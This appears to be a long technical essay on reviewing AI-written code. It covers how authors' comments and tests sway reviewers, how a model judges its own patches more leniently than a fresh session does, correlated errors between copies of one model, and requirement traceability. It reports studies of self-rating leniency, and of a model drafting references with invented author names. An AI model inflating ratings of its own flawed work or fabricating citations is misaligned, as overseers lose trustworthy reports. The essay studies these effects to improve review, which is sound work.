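About 430 faulty programs should be enough to distinguish a 90% detection rate from a 95% one. Small exercises would yield too few. In Haeri and Ghelichi's HumanEval+ runs, Claude Opus 4.8 got only two of 72 programs wrong, and at that rate the experimenters would need more than 15,000 programs to get 430 faulty ones. They would have to use larger applications, like those in *TestSuiteBench*, where strong models still make mistakes and the specifications are long enough for a tester to lose track of a rule.

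The most useful comparison would give all testers the detailed rules and show the code to only some of them. If both groups catch equally many faults, teams could stop hiding the code and put the effort into writing better rules. If the testers who see the code catch fewer, even a good specification does not offset the effect of seeing it, and code-blind testing is worth the effort. The two-session arrangement would be worth its extra complexity only if it triggered more faults than fully blind testing without accepting more of them as correct behavior.

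## How the author's view reaches the reviewer through comments, docstrings and tests

Even without the conversation, a reviewer can learn what the author believed, because authors also write their beliefs into the work they deliver. They choose names for the program's parts, explain lines in comments, and describe each function in a docstring, a short text at its top. They usually add tests and a commit message, which summarises the change. The author of Ana's payment service might have written this:

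```python
def create_payment(session, request):
    """Repeating a request with the same retry key
    in one session returns the saved result."""
    # Safe to retry: a key can never charge a card twice.
    customer_key = (session.id, request.retry_key)
    if customer_key not in saved_results:
        saved_results[customer_key] = charge_card(request)
    return saved_results[customer_key]
```

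The comment is false, because Ana can log in again and pay twice. The docstring describes the code accurately but gets the requirement wrong, since keys should stay valid across sessions. The name `customer_key` suggests the key belongs to a customer, although the code builds it from a session. Suppose the commit message is "Make payment retries safe", and the author's test logs in once, pays twice with key 17 and finds one transaction. The test is correct and passes, but it covers only the easy case of a retry within one session.

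Some of this text could help the reviewer. Anyone who compares "in one session" with the specification's rule about login sessions can find the fault without reading the code. The comment is more dangerous because it gives a conclusion with no detail to check against the specification.

### Comments on unchanged code

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), Moon, Hwang and colleagues measured how much such text changes a model's verdict. For each of five programming languages, they took 200 beginners' contest problems, each with one correct and one faulty solution written by people. They removed all comments from the solutions. Six models judged each program against the task description, then judged it again after changes that did not affect its behaviour, such as adding the comment "correct code", adding two or three comments that described the task wrongly, or replacing every variable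 name with 24 random letters. The table gives the share of Python programs that four of the models approved.

| Judge and programs | Unchanged | "Correct code" | Wrong description | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, correct | 84.7% | 92.2% | 60.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4o, faulty | 36.9% | 49.0% | 17.5% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, correct | 79.7% | 88.1% | 68.8% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, faulty | 36.5% | 48.2% | 23.5% | 48.2% |
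| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct | 64.2% | 82.8% | 48.7% | 73.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, faulty | 19.3% | 34.7% | 14.5% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, correct | 49.0% | 83.3% | 24.5% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, faulty | 16.5% | 41.9% | 7.0% | 18.1% |

The two-word comment made every judge approve more programs, both faulty and correct. Claude's accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 74%, because it had been rejecting too many correct programs, while GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 72%. The comment mostly made the judges more willing to approve, and had much less effect on their ability to tell correct programs from faulty ones. A team that relies on the reviewer to stop faulty releases would still let more of them through.

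Wrong descriptions instead made the judges stricter. These descriptions fitted neither the task nor the code, so a judge had grounds to object. An author's mistaken docstring usually fits the code, as the one in the payment function does. The experiment therefore shows that descriptions influence judges, but not that a docstring like this one would lead them to approve the double charge.

These judges are older models, and even with no comments some approved more than a third of the faulty programs. Newer models make far fewer mistakes on short functions. Farrag (2026) tested six of them in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. When asked only for a verdict, they approved 1.0% of the buggy programs and rejected 3.7% of the correct ones, after Farrag corrected errors in the benchmarks' labels. The problems were different, so the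 rates aren't directly comparable, but a misleading comment probably has less effect on a reviewer that can easily work out the right answer. It may matter more in a large program, where a fault might, for example, appear only after a second login.

People can also gain confidence from a comment without becoming more accurate. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) showed 86 Python programmers functions, each with an assertion (a line of code that checks the function's result), and asked whether the assertion was right. Some assertions had no comment, and others had a comment that described the assertion exactly, too strictly, too loosely or wrongly.

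The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Comments did not improve their judgments overall. The programmers were less accurate with poor comments than with exact ones, and poor comments raised their average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment.

### Author names, commit messages and earlier verdicts

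*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that model-based security scanners routinely receive information beyond the code, including commit messages, the author's identity and the results of earlier analysis. The study kept the code identical and varied the author's prestige, the wording of the task, and whether an earlier analysis had called the code safe or vulnerable. All eight models were susceptible to these cues, according to the summary in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). As with the "correct code" comment, the cues mainly changed how readily the models reported a problem.

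Commit messages were not one of the three cues, but "Make payment retries safe" resembles an earlier verdict, and it comes from the person whose work is under review. Claims about the author's skill may matter less. When Moon and colleagues added comments implying that an expert had written the code, GPT-4o approved 39.2% of the faulty Python programs, up from 36.9%. Comments such as "I'm new to coding" had a larger effect, changing accuracy by an average of 5.6 points across the models and languages, usually by making the models more likely to reject code.

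Seeing someone else's verdict doesn't necessarily make human reviewers worse at finding faults. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) describe an experiment with 85 developers. They showed some of them an earlier reviewer's comment about one bug and hid it from the others, then counted who found a second bug of the same kind and who found a bug of another kind.

One comment pointed out a missing check for empty values, a kind of bug that reviewers rarely look for. Of the 21 developers who saw the comment, 13 found the second missing check, compared with 2 of the 17 who did not see it. A comment about an unhandled corner case made no clear difference. Another such case was found by 10 of the 22 developers who saw that comment and 8 of the 25 who did not.

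Spadini and colleagues expected the comments to distract people from other bugs but found no significant evidence that they did. But the groups were small. Of the people shown the comment about empty values, 14 of 21 found the other kind of bug, compared with 14 of 17 people not shown it, so the comment may have distracted some of them. The comments were also accurate criticisms from another reviewer, whereas an author's assurance that the code is safe gives the reader nothing new to look for.

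### The author's passing tests

The author's tests can influence a reviewer by suggesting which cases matter and, when they pass, by providing evidence that the program works. Some developers in *Primers or Reminders?* said they had missed a corner case because they assumed the tests covered every corner case. Everyone in that experiment saw the tests, so it can't show whether those developers would have done better without them.

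Spadini, Palomba and colleagues did make that comparison in an earlier experiment, *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019). They had 92 developers review changes to a small open-source project. Some saw the tests first, some saw the production code (the program itself) first, and some saw only the production code. Those given both could switch between them.

| What the developers read | Bugs found in production code | Maintainability problems found in production code | Bugs found in tests |
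|---|---|---|---|
| Tests first | 28% | 8% | 40% |
| Production code first | 33% | 21% | 17% |
| Production code only | 28% | 18% | not shown |

The groups did not differ statistically significantly in the production bugs they found, so the experiment gives no sign that the author's tests made reviewers miss faults in the program. With about 60 reviews in each group, it could have missed a modest effect. It also did not use tests that shared a misreading with the code, which is the case that worries Sion and April. The clear differences were that reviewers who started with the tests found more bugs in the tests but fewer maintainability problems, such as misleading names, in the production code.

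Reviewers usually give tests less attention than the program. A 2018 study found that test files were as likely to contain defects as production files, but reviewers discussed them less, especially when both were in the same change. In a follow-up study, *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that discussion of test quality and defects fell further after projects began running checks automatically with GitHub Actions. Passing checks may reassure reviewers enough that fewer of them ask what the checks cover.

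Models seem less easily influenced in this way. Farrag cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which telling two model judges that all tests had passed did not significantly change their verdicts. Farrag also cites a study by Guo and colleagues in which five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable code changes when given official test results instead of unchecked evidence. In Farrag's own experiment, showing reviewers the results of running the requirement's examples on the program reduced false rejections by 1.5 points, though the effect was uncertain after the label corrections.

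Official tests and a requirement's own examples have the advantage that the program's author did not choose them. Ana's reviewer would gain much less from the author's test result, because the author tested only one login session. A reviewer benefits from knowing which cases the test covered, and can learn this by reading the test or a description of it.

### Removing the author's text

The simplest remedy is to delete comments and docstrings before review. Software can do this automatically, but the deletion also removes information about what the code should do. Vitale, Scalabrino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, give the example of a method that sorts a list of words. Its code is correct only if capital letters should affect the order, and a comment may be the only place that states whether they should. In a real example, a method emptied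 a queue but failed to notify nearby devices. The comment above it mentioned the notification, so a reader could see that the code for it was missing.

Vitale and colleagues trained two small models to repair buggy Java methods, with and without comments in the training data. For the versions trained with comments, having comments present during repair raised the share of fixes that exactly matched the developers' own from 2.8% to 9.8% for one model and from 5.1% to 12.8% for the other. The versions trained without comments improved much less, from 3.3% to 3.7% and from 5.6% to 7.9%.

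The experiment probably overstates what comments are worth in practice. GPT-3.5 wrote them from the repaired methods, because comments based on the buggy versions might have repeated the bugs. The comments therefore worked much like a specification. A reviewer who already has a good specification should lose less without the comments, but may still lose facts that appear nowhere else. For example, the author might have noted that the payment company accepts only 32 characters of a retry key, which would explain why the server shortens longer keys. A docstring may also be the only description of function behavior that the rest of the program relies on, such as returning the saved result for a repeated request instead of an error.

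Deleting comments from the reviewer's copy also prevents the reviewer from reporting false ones. A false comment such as "A key can never charge a card twice" would stay in the delivered file and could mislead the next person who changes it.

Renaming variables is a worse remedy, at least with random names. Random names made Moon and colleagues' judges more lenient in 80% of cases. In a further test with Gemini on Python, even two-letter random names made the judge more lenient, and longer names increased the effect, but single-letter names made the judge stricter. In the payment function, thorough renaming would hide the misleading `customer_key` but also `session.id`, the name that reveals the fault. A reviewer would then have to trace the value back to the login code to identify it.

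### Reading the author's text later

A reviewer can instead read the author's tests after writing its own. One developer in *Test-Driven Code Review* worked in this order, reading the production code first to "form my own opinion of what should be tested". Writing the first tests from the specification is safer for a model, because faulty code can mislead a test writer too. Ana's reviewer might then test a second login before seeing the author's one-session test.

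This order adds a round of work, and some of the reviewer's tests will duplicate the author's. In Sion and April's experiment, the reviewer never saw the author's tests, which is simpler but leaves them unchecked. They are worth checking because the team will rely on them after later changes and they may cover a case that the specification omits. Developers who saw the production code before the tests found fewer than half as many bugs in the tests as those who saw the tests first, so making the author's tests a separate review task may help.

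Comments can also stay in view if the reviewer treats each one as a claim to check. For "A key can never charge a card twice", the reviewer would ask whether any sequence of requests lets one key produce two charges, and the test with a second login would answer that. This takes more work as comments accumulate, and many claims will not be worth a test.

Telling a model to think of tests first is probably not enough to stop comments from swaying its review. When Moon and colleagues told Gemini to generate test cases before judging Python programs, the "correct code" comment still raised its approval of faulty programs by 6.7 points, compared with 11.7 under the original instructions. The new instructions also reduced its accuracy on programs without added comments from 71.6% to about 67%, mainly because it rejected more correct ones. Another study, cited in *Trusting the Tool*, had more success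 by requiring models to reason from evidence first. Without that requirement, models looking for signs of poor design adopted false premises from their instructions.

Running the tests gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't depend on how persuasive a comment is. According to *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), earlier research found that checkers that run code and checkers that only read it have complementary strengths and work best together. Running the program can show whether a second login causes a second charge, but testing a comment's claim that the payment company limits keys to 32 characters requires access to that company's system. Without that access, the reviewer should mark the comment as unverified and ask someone who can find out.

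## Whether a fresh instance of the author's model is independent

A reviewer that is the same model as the author can repeat the author's mistake even if it never sees the author's conversation, comments or tests. Suppose the model that wrote Ana's payment service tends to assume that each customer has a single login session. A fresh instance of that model won't see the remark in which the author made this assumption, but it may also make the assumption.

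A reviewer can therefore share both the author's conversation and the author's trained model, with its knowledge, habits and gaps. Opening a new session removes only the conversation. How much this helps depends on how many of the author's mistakes came from the conversation.

### Rating one's own patch

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models judge their own work in the conversation where they wrote it. Each model wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a public collection of real bug reports, and rated each patch's correctness out of ten. SWE-bench's official tests determined which patches worked.

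The model rated the patch under one of three arrangements. In the first, it wrote and rated the patch in a single response. In the second, the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the user gave the issue and the patch to a fresh session of the same model, with no indication of who had written the patch.

Khullar and colleagues measured the ratings' *discrimination*, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. For GPT-5's patches, discrimination was 0.99 in a fresh session, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn, and 0.89 when GPT-5 rated it in the same response. Discrimination fell mainly because GPT-5 rated its broken patches more generously.

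The layout of the conversation alone doesn't explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its discrimination stayed at 0.99 even when the patch appeared in what looked like Claude's own previous turn. The effect apparently depends on the model having actually written the patch. Telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Khullar and colleagues found that, on a different set of patches containing security flaws, the stated author typically changed a model's average rating by less than half a point out of ten.

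This is good evidence for moving the review out of the author's session, and a reason not to worry much about whether the new session knows who the author was. It fits Farrag's finding that reading a conversation did not make reviewers miss more visible defects, since those reviewers had not written the designs. The fresh session had the issue as well as the patch, so its review was close to specification-only review.

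The conversations were short, however, and contained little besides the request and the patch. The score of 0.99 also suggests that the model could recognise most of its own broken patches as bad. The experiment therefore had few chances to reveal mistakes that the model would miss in any session.

### An advantage that shrank

Song set reviewers the harder task of finding individual errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. One error, in a function that counts business days, made Saturday a working day. The same model reviewed each artifact three times in each arrangement. The table gives the F1 scores.

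| Arrangement | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, artifact only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | excluded | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, original prompt and artifact | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of *Cross-Context Review* reported that reviewing in a fresh session clearly beat reviewing in the original session. Its statistical test used only the first of three runs. It also stated that the ranking held in all three runs, although the fresh session came first in only one.

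Song later audited the records while reusing them for another paper. In one run of the original-session reviews, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because nobody could confirm that the descriptions were the model's unedited words. That leaves the fresh session with an advantage of 1.5 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.26). Including the run would make the advantage statistically significant (p = 0.043), so the original claim depends on records that nobody can verify. Song describes this model's other runs as unverified too, since the raw output was not saved for any of them.

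The fresh session still did better than a second review in the original session (p = 0.004). But in the second review, the model was prompted to focus on parts it had not mentioned before, so it may have left out errors it had already reported. Also, many of the fresh reviews were in English, while most of the others were in Korean, and the scoring program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have lowered the fresh reviews' scores, though reviewing in English may also have helped the model reason.

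Even a reliable difference would not isolate the effect of the conversation, because the fresh reviewer also lacked the request. A fresh session given the request scored slightly below a single review in the original session, but Song did not test that difference.

Khullar and colleagues' result is therefore the better evidence that reviewing in a fresh session helps, but it concerns judging whether a whole patch works. It is unproven that a fresh session finds particular errors better than a single review in the original session.

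Song's data are more informative about which errors each reviewer found. Song measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of errors both found divided by the number either found. The overlap averaged 52% between two fresh Claude sessions and 60% between a fresh session and the original, so leaving the conversation did not noticeably change which errors Claude noticed. A fresh Claude session overlapped 46% with GPT-5.4 and 37% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model. These figures suggest that what a reviewer notices depends more on the model than on the conversation, but the comparisons are rough because two reviews that find very different numbers of errors will overlap less anyway.

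### Programmers who never met

Engineers faced a similar question long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system runs every version and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely be wrong on the same input, so the vote will almost always be right.

Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those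 of a trusted reference program.

The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But they failed together far too often. Take version 8, from Virginia, which failed 323 times, and version 20, from Irvine, which failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be

$$\frac{323 \times 936}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.3.$$

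Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs on which version 8 failed, although the two were written by students at different universities. If failures were independent, two or more of the 27 versions would be expected to fail together on about 127 inputs, given their individual failure rates, but they did so on 1,255.

Knight and Leveson traced some of these failures to mistakes that several programmers had made separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes gave different answers at this program's limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame,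 because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

Supporters of N-version programming objected that the students had used a casual process. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had concluded only that the versions of this program did not fail independently. They added that a NASA-led group had since reached the same conclusion with 20 programs from four universities.

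Voting still helped a lot. According to the reply, a single version failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a vote among three failed on about 40. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one input per million, by a calculation from the published failure counts. Anyone who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

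The reply also bears on code-blind testing, because Knight and Leveson thought that people who construct test data are likely to make the same common errors as programmers. A tester who forgets about 180 degrees will not think to test it. Hiding the code from that tester would not help, because the code did not cause the oversight.

### Models that fail alike

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with coding agents in place of students. They used the original specification, five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. These programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

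One mistake accounted for most of the shared failures. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. This shortcut made programs written in different languages by different companies' models fail on exactly the same inputs. A fresh reviewer who took the same shortcut would get the same wrong answer and approve the program.

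As in the original experiment, voting reduced failures. Ron and colleagues found that the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote among three. Voting did not help when two of the three programs had made the shared mistake.

That experiment had only one program from each combination of agent, model and language, so it provides little evidence about copies of one model. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) directly compared combining solutions from the same model with combining solutions from different models. They had twelve models write many solutions to each of 224 contest problems, then simulated votes among three solutions. Votes among solutions from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought, compared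 with 44% for solutions from different models. All twelve models gained more from being combined with other models than with themselves.

Changing the instructions helped much less. Votes among solutions written under the same prompt achieved 41% of the possible improvement, and votes among solutions written under different prompts achieved 44%, even though one of those prompts explicitly asked for unconventional solutions. This suggests that telling a fresh copy to think differently may do little to make it more independent, although reviewing a program is a different task from writing one.

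Programs from the same model also failed alike more often on unusual inputs, such as the largest or smallest permitted values. A reviewer is most useful on these inputs, because the author's own tests tend to cover the ordinary ones. Nogueira and colleagues mostly tested small or older models on self-contained puzzles, so the percentages may not apply to current agents working on large applications.

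### Agreement between judges

Studies of models that answer questions or judge answers have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

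That baseline is too low, because question writers usually include a tempting wrong answer. Even people who had never met would agree on it more than a third of the time. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did models built on the same architecture, and tempting answers cannot explain those differences.

The more accurate two models were, the more their errors agreed, even when they came from different companies. If this applies to code review, two strong models from different companies may be less independent than they seem. But Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models were less similar to those of other models. The two studies measure different things, which may explain the conflict. On a multiple-choice test, some of the strong models' "errors" are probably correct answers marked wrong because the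 answer key is mistaken, and strong models would tend to agree on those.

Kim and colleagues also had models judge other models' answers against their own. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was greater for models from the judge's own company. A fresh instance reviewing its own model's work is the extreme case.

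*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts a number on what correlated judges are worth. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, their combined votes carry about as much information as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent votes. The nine models in the study had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 items, and independence would have predicted fewer than one.

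It is less clear how much independence a team gains by using a different company's model. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that correctness had a correlation of 0.67 within a family of models and 0.53 across families. The difference is real, but 0.53 is still high. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. A different provider's model therefore seems somewhat more independent at best, and a team cannot assume that it is.

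A team also cannot check for independence by whether the reviewer agrees with the author. As *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out, if models share an error consistently, there is no contradiction to detect. If two copies both wrongly treat retry keys as belonging to the login session, they will agree on that point every time.

### One review from each of two models

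In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song tested whether a different model makes a better second reviewer. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review, each based only on the artifact, together found 85 of the 150 planted errors (56.7%). Two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (42.7%), a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006).

But GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. On the 29 artifacts for which Song had complete records, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. This difference of about four points could be chance (p = 0.18), so the experiment can't separate the value of a different model from the value of a more capable one. The mixed pair in the main comparison also happened to be among the higher-scoring ones. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found 30.0% to 42.7%.

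The same arithmetic that Knight and Leveson used shows how independent the two models were. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If the misses were independent, both models would have missed about

$$\frac{94 \times 86}{150} \approx 54$$

errors. They both missed 65. The two models complemented each other, but not as well as two unrelated reviewers would have. Some of the excess probably arose because certain errors were hard for anyone to find, which would have happened even if the models had nothing in common.

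A different model also has its own gaps. Song classified about 9% of the other models' false alarms as objections based on what the reviewer did or didn't know. Most of these were claims that some feature or tool of the author's model did not exist. Ability also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0% with the request and the artifact, while a fresh Claude session scored 28.6% with only the artifact. In Sion and April's experiment, a reviewer from a second provider also caught fewer faults than a fresh copy of the author's model.

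Which model reviews better may depend on the type of work. On code, the fresh Claude reviewer had the highest F1, 40.7% compared with 29.8% for GPT-5.4 given the same material. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored higher, with 40.7% compared with Claude's 24.5%. Song suggests that Claude's familiarity with its own programming style helped it on code. With only ten artifacts in each category and no significance tests, these results are tentative but worth investigating.

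### Planted errors and the author's own

Planted errors are a poor test of whether a model shares its author's gaps. Claude planted the errors in Song's artifacts on request, so it knew they were wrong, and a fresh copy of Claude had a fair chance of recognising them. Experimenters cannot plant the errors that matter most for this question, which are the ones the author makes while believing it is right.

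Song did make one small check on errors of the second kind, using an existing collection of mistakes that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had made in their answers. Two reviews by the model that had made the mistake caught about as many errors as one review by that model and one by Claude 3 Opus. The mixed pair caught half a percentage point more, with a plausible range from 1.2 points fewer to 2.2 points more. All these models date from early 2024 or before, and the paired reviews by the same model differed only in the wording of the prompt. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a second model necessarily helps.

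A fresh session can catch its own model's natural errors, at least with the right task, as happened during the writing of *Cross-Context Review*. Song's draft had wrong or invented author names in seven of its 15 references. A fresh session doing a general review found 15 other errors but did not flag the names. Song then opened another session to verify the references, and it found the incorrect names. The model apparently checked plausible names only when given a specific task that called for it.

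### What a fresh copy can fairly claim

A fresh copy that has not seen the conversation cannot have picked up a misreading from the author's remarks, and it avoids the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured. This separation meets part of IEEE 1012's definition of technical independence.

It does not make the copy's mistakes statistically independent of the author's, and a team should not calculate as if it did. Suppose the author's own checks miss 10% of faults and a fresh reviewer also misses 10%. If the misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. With a correlation of φ between them, the share *p* that each misses leads to a joint share of

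$$p^2 + \varphi\,p\,(1-p).$$

If the correlation were 0.39, as it was for the nine judges, both readings would miss 4.5% of the faults. The second reading would still catch more than half of what the first had missed, so it may well be worth doing. But a team that expected to miss only 1% would release four or five times as many faults as it had planned for. Nobody has measured the correlation for an author and a fresh copy reviewing real code, so 0.39 is only an illustration.

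To measure whether a fresh instance is independent, an experimenter would need two models of roughly similar ability, A and B. Each would write programs from the same detailed specifications, and hidden tests would identify the programs with natural errors. Fresh sessions of both models would then review all the faulty programs, along with some correct ones to count false rejections. Every reviewer would get the specification, the code and the same token budget, but not the conversation that produced the code. Song recommends a similar design, in which the author, the reviewer and the conversation vary separately.

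Let *M*(A, B) be the share of B's errors that reviewer A misses, and so on for the other pairs. The quantity of interest is

$$D = \big[M(A,A) - M(B,A)\big] - \big[M(A,B) - M(B,B)\big].$$

The first bracket shows how much worse A is than B at finding A's errors, and the second shows the same for B's errors. If A is simply a weaker reviewer, both brackets grow by the same amount and *D* does not change. *D* also stays the same if A's errors are simply harder to find, because both reviewers miss more of them. *D* is positive only if a reviewer has particular difficulty finding its own errors.

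For example, suppose A misses 40% of A's errors and B misses 25% of them, while A misses 30% of B's errors and B misses 35% of them. Then *D* is 15 minus −5, or 20 points. On average, each model misses 10 points more of its own errors than its general ability and the difficulty of the work would predict.

Repeating the reviews with the author's conversation in view would measure the effect of seeing that conversation in the same units as *D*. If *D* were near zero, a team could choose its reviewer by ability and price, and a fresh copy of the author's model would do as well as any other model of the same quality. If *D* were large and the conversation made little difference, opening a new session would solve only the smaller problem, and the team should spend its money on a different model that is at least as capable.

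## Checking the work one requirement at a time

A reviewer asked only whether a program meets its specification can compare the two at a few points and approve the program. Afterwards, nobody can tell which requirements the reviewer checked. Safety-critical projects address this through *traceability*, a record that connects each requirement to the work that fulfils it.

### Links in both directions

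In a traced project, each requirement links to the part of the design that addresses it, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An engineer can start from the requirement "a repeated request creates no second transaction" and find the function that implements it, or discover that no test covers it. The links also run from each piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

DO-178C, the civil aviation software standard, requires checks in both directions, from requirements to code and from code to requirements. For more critical software, developers also run the tests written from the requirements and must explain any code that never ran. The tests may lack a case, the specification may lack a requirement, or the code may not belong in the aircraft. To keep a behaviour that no higher requirement calls for, developers write a requirement for it and tell the people who assess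 the system's safety.

*TraceLLM* (2026) describes this work as laborious and error-prone in large projects. According to *R2Code* (2026), links are often missing because nobody recorded them consistently, so someone has to reconstruct them later. *ReqToCode* (2026) proposes building the links into the code from the start. That would avoid the reconstruction, but a link written by the programmer is only the programmer's claim. The programmer who wrote Ana's payment service could in good faith have linked the faulty lookup to the rule about login sessions.

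### The same procedure with a model

A reviewing model can follow the same practice in four steps:

1. Split the specification into statements that a program could violate, and set aside sentences that are vague or contradictory.
2. Find the code that bears on each statement, including settings and functions in other files.
3. Decide whether the code satisfies the statement, violates it or leaves the matter unclear, and give the evidence.
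4. List the code that no statement accounts for.

In *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026) describe a system that does the first three steps, and they try it on a car's WiFi security software. One model extracts the statements and another checks the code against them. The second model may not accept a function's name or a comment as evidence. It may report that the code breaks a prohibition only if it finds a path that leads to the forbidden behaviour.

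The first step found defects in the requirement itself for 75 of the 222 items analysed. One password rule required capitals, small letters, digits and special characters but gave an example that broke the rule, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. The second model reported eight failures or uncertain cases in software that had already passed its tests, and the developers fixed one serious bug. Zhou and colleagues saw no false alarms among the findings they inspected, but they did not measure how many statements or faults the models had missed.

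Splitting a specification can also change its meaning. In *FCP* (Shashank, 2026), each statement includes a word-for-word quotation from the specification, and a program confirms that the quotation appears there. Two models then translate each statement into a formal property without seeing the code or each other's work. In a study of four hardware designs, only 44 of 98 translations matched the intended meaning. Comparing the two models' translations helped find errors, since all 45 disagreements involved one.

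### Three requirements of the payment service

Suppose the author of Ana's payment service has repaired the session fault, and the specification contains these statements:

- **A.** The server keeps the result of a payment for one day and returns it if the same user repeats the request with the same retry key, even after a new login.
- **B.** The server refuses a payment request that arrives more than one day after the purchase.
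- **C.** However late the app retries, one purchase leads to at most one charge.

The reviewer's table might look like this:

| Statement | Relevant code | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saving and looking up results | Satisfied | The code files results by user and key and deletes them 24 hours after the charge. A test with a second login finds one transaction. |
| B | Date check on each request | Satisfied on one reading of "one day" | The code accepts purchases made today or yesterday and refuses older ones. |
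| C | Both of the above | Violated | Purchase on Monday at 9:00, retry on Tuesday at 15:00, two charges. |
| None | Line that cuts retry keys to 32 characters | Unexplained | Two purchases whose keys share their first 32 characters would count as one. |

Statement C has no code of its own. It relies on the saved result to prevent a second charge for the first day, and on the date check after that. The server deletes Monday's result at 9:00 on Tuesday but accepts the request until midnight, so for fifteen hours neither protection works. A reviewer who writes "satisfied, see A and B" will miss this gap. To find it, the reviewer has to put both time limits on one timeline. The author could close the gap by refusing requests 24 hours after the purchase. The charge can't come before the purchase, so the saved result would then last at least as long as the server accepts retries.

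### Finding the relevant code

Ana's service is small enough for a model to read all of it for every statement. In a larger system, the second step becomes a research problem that people have worked on since the 1990s, according to *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (2026).

In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on three Java systems (for tourism, health care and drones) that came with lists of the correct links between requirements and code. The table gives averages over the three systems, with precision and recall calculated for links instead of defects.

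| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the 20 most similar files, then judge each separately | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Read all the code in one pass | 43.5% | 50.4% |
| Read all the code, preferring extra links to missed ones | 17.8% | 80.9% |
| Same preference, with two agents arguing and a third deciding | 24.5% | 71.0% |

A reviewer using the cautious one-pass method would never look at half of the relevant files, while more than four out of five files suggested by the generous one would be irrelevant. These results come from a 2025 model, so current models probably do better.

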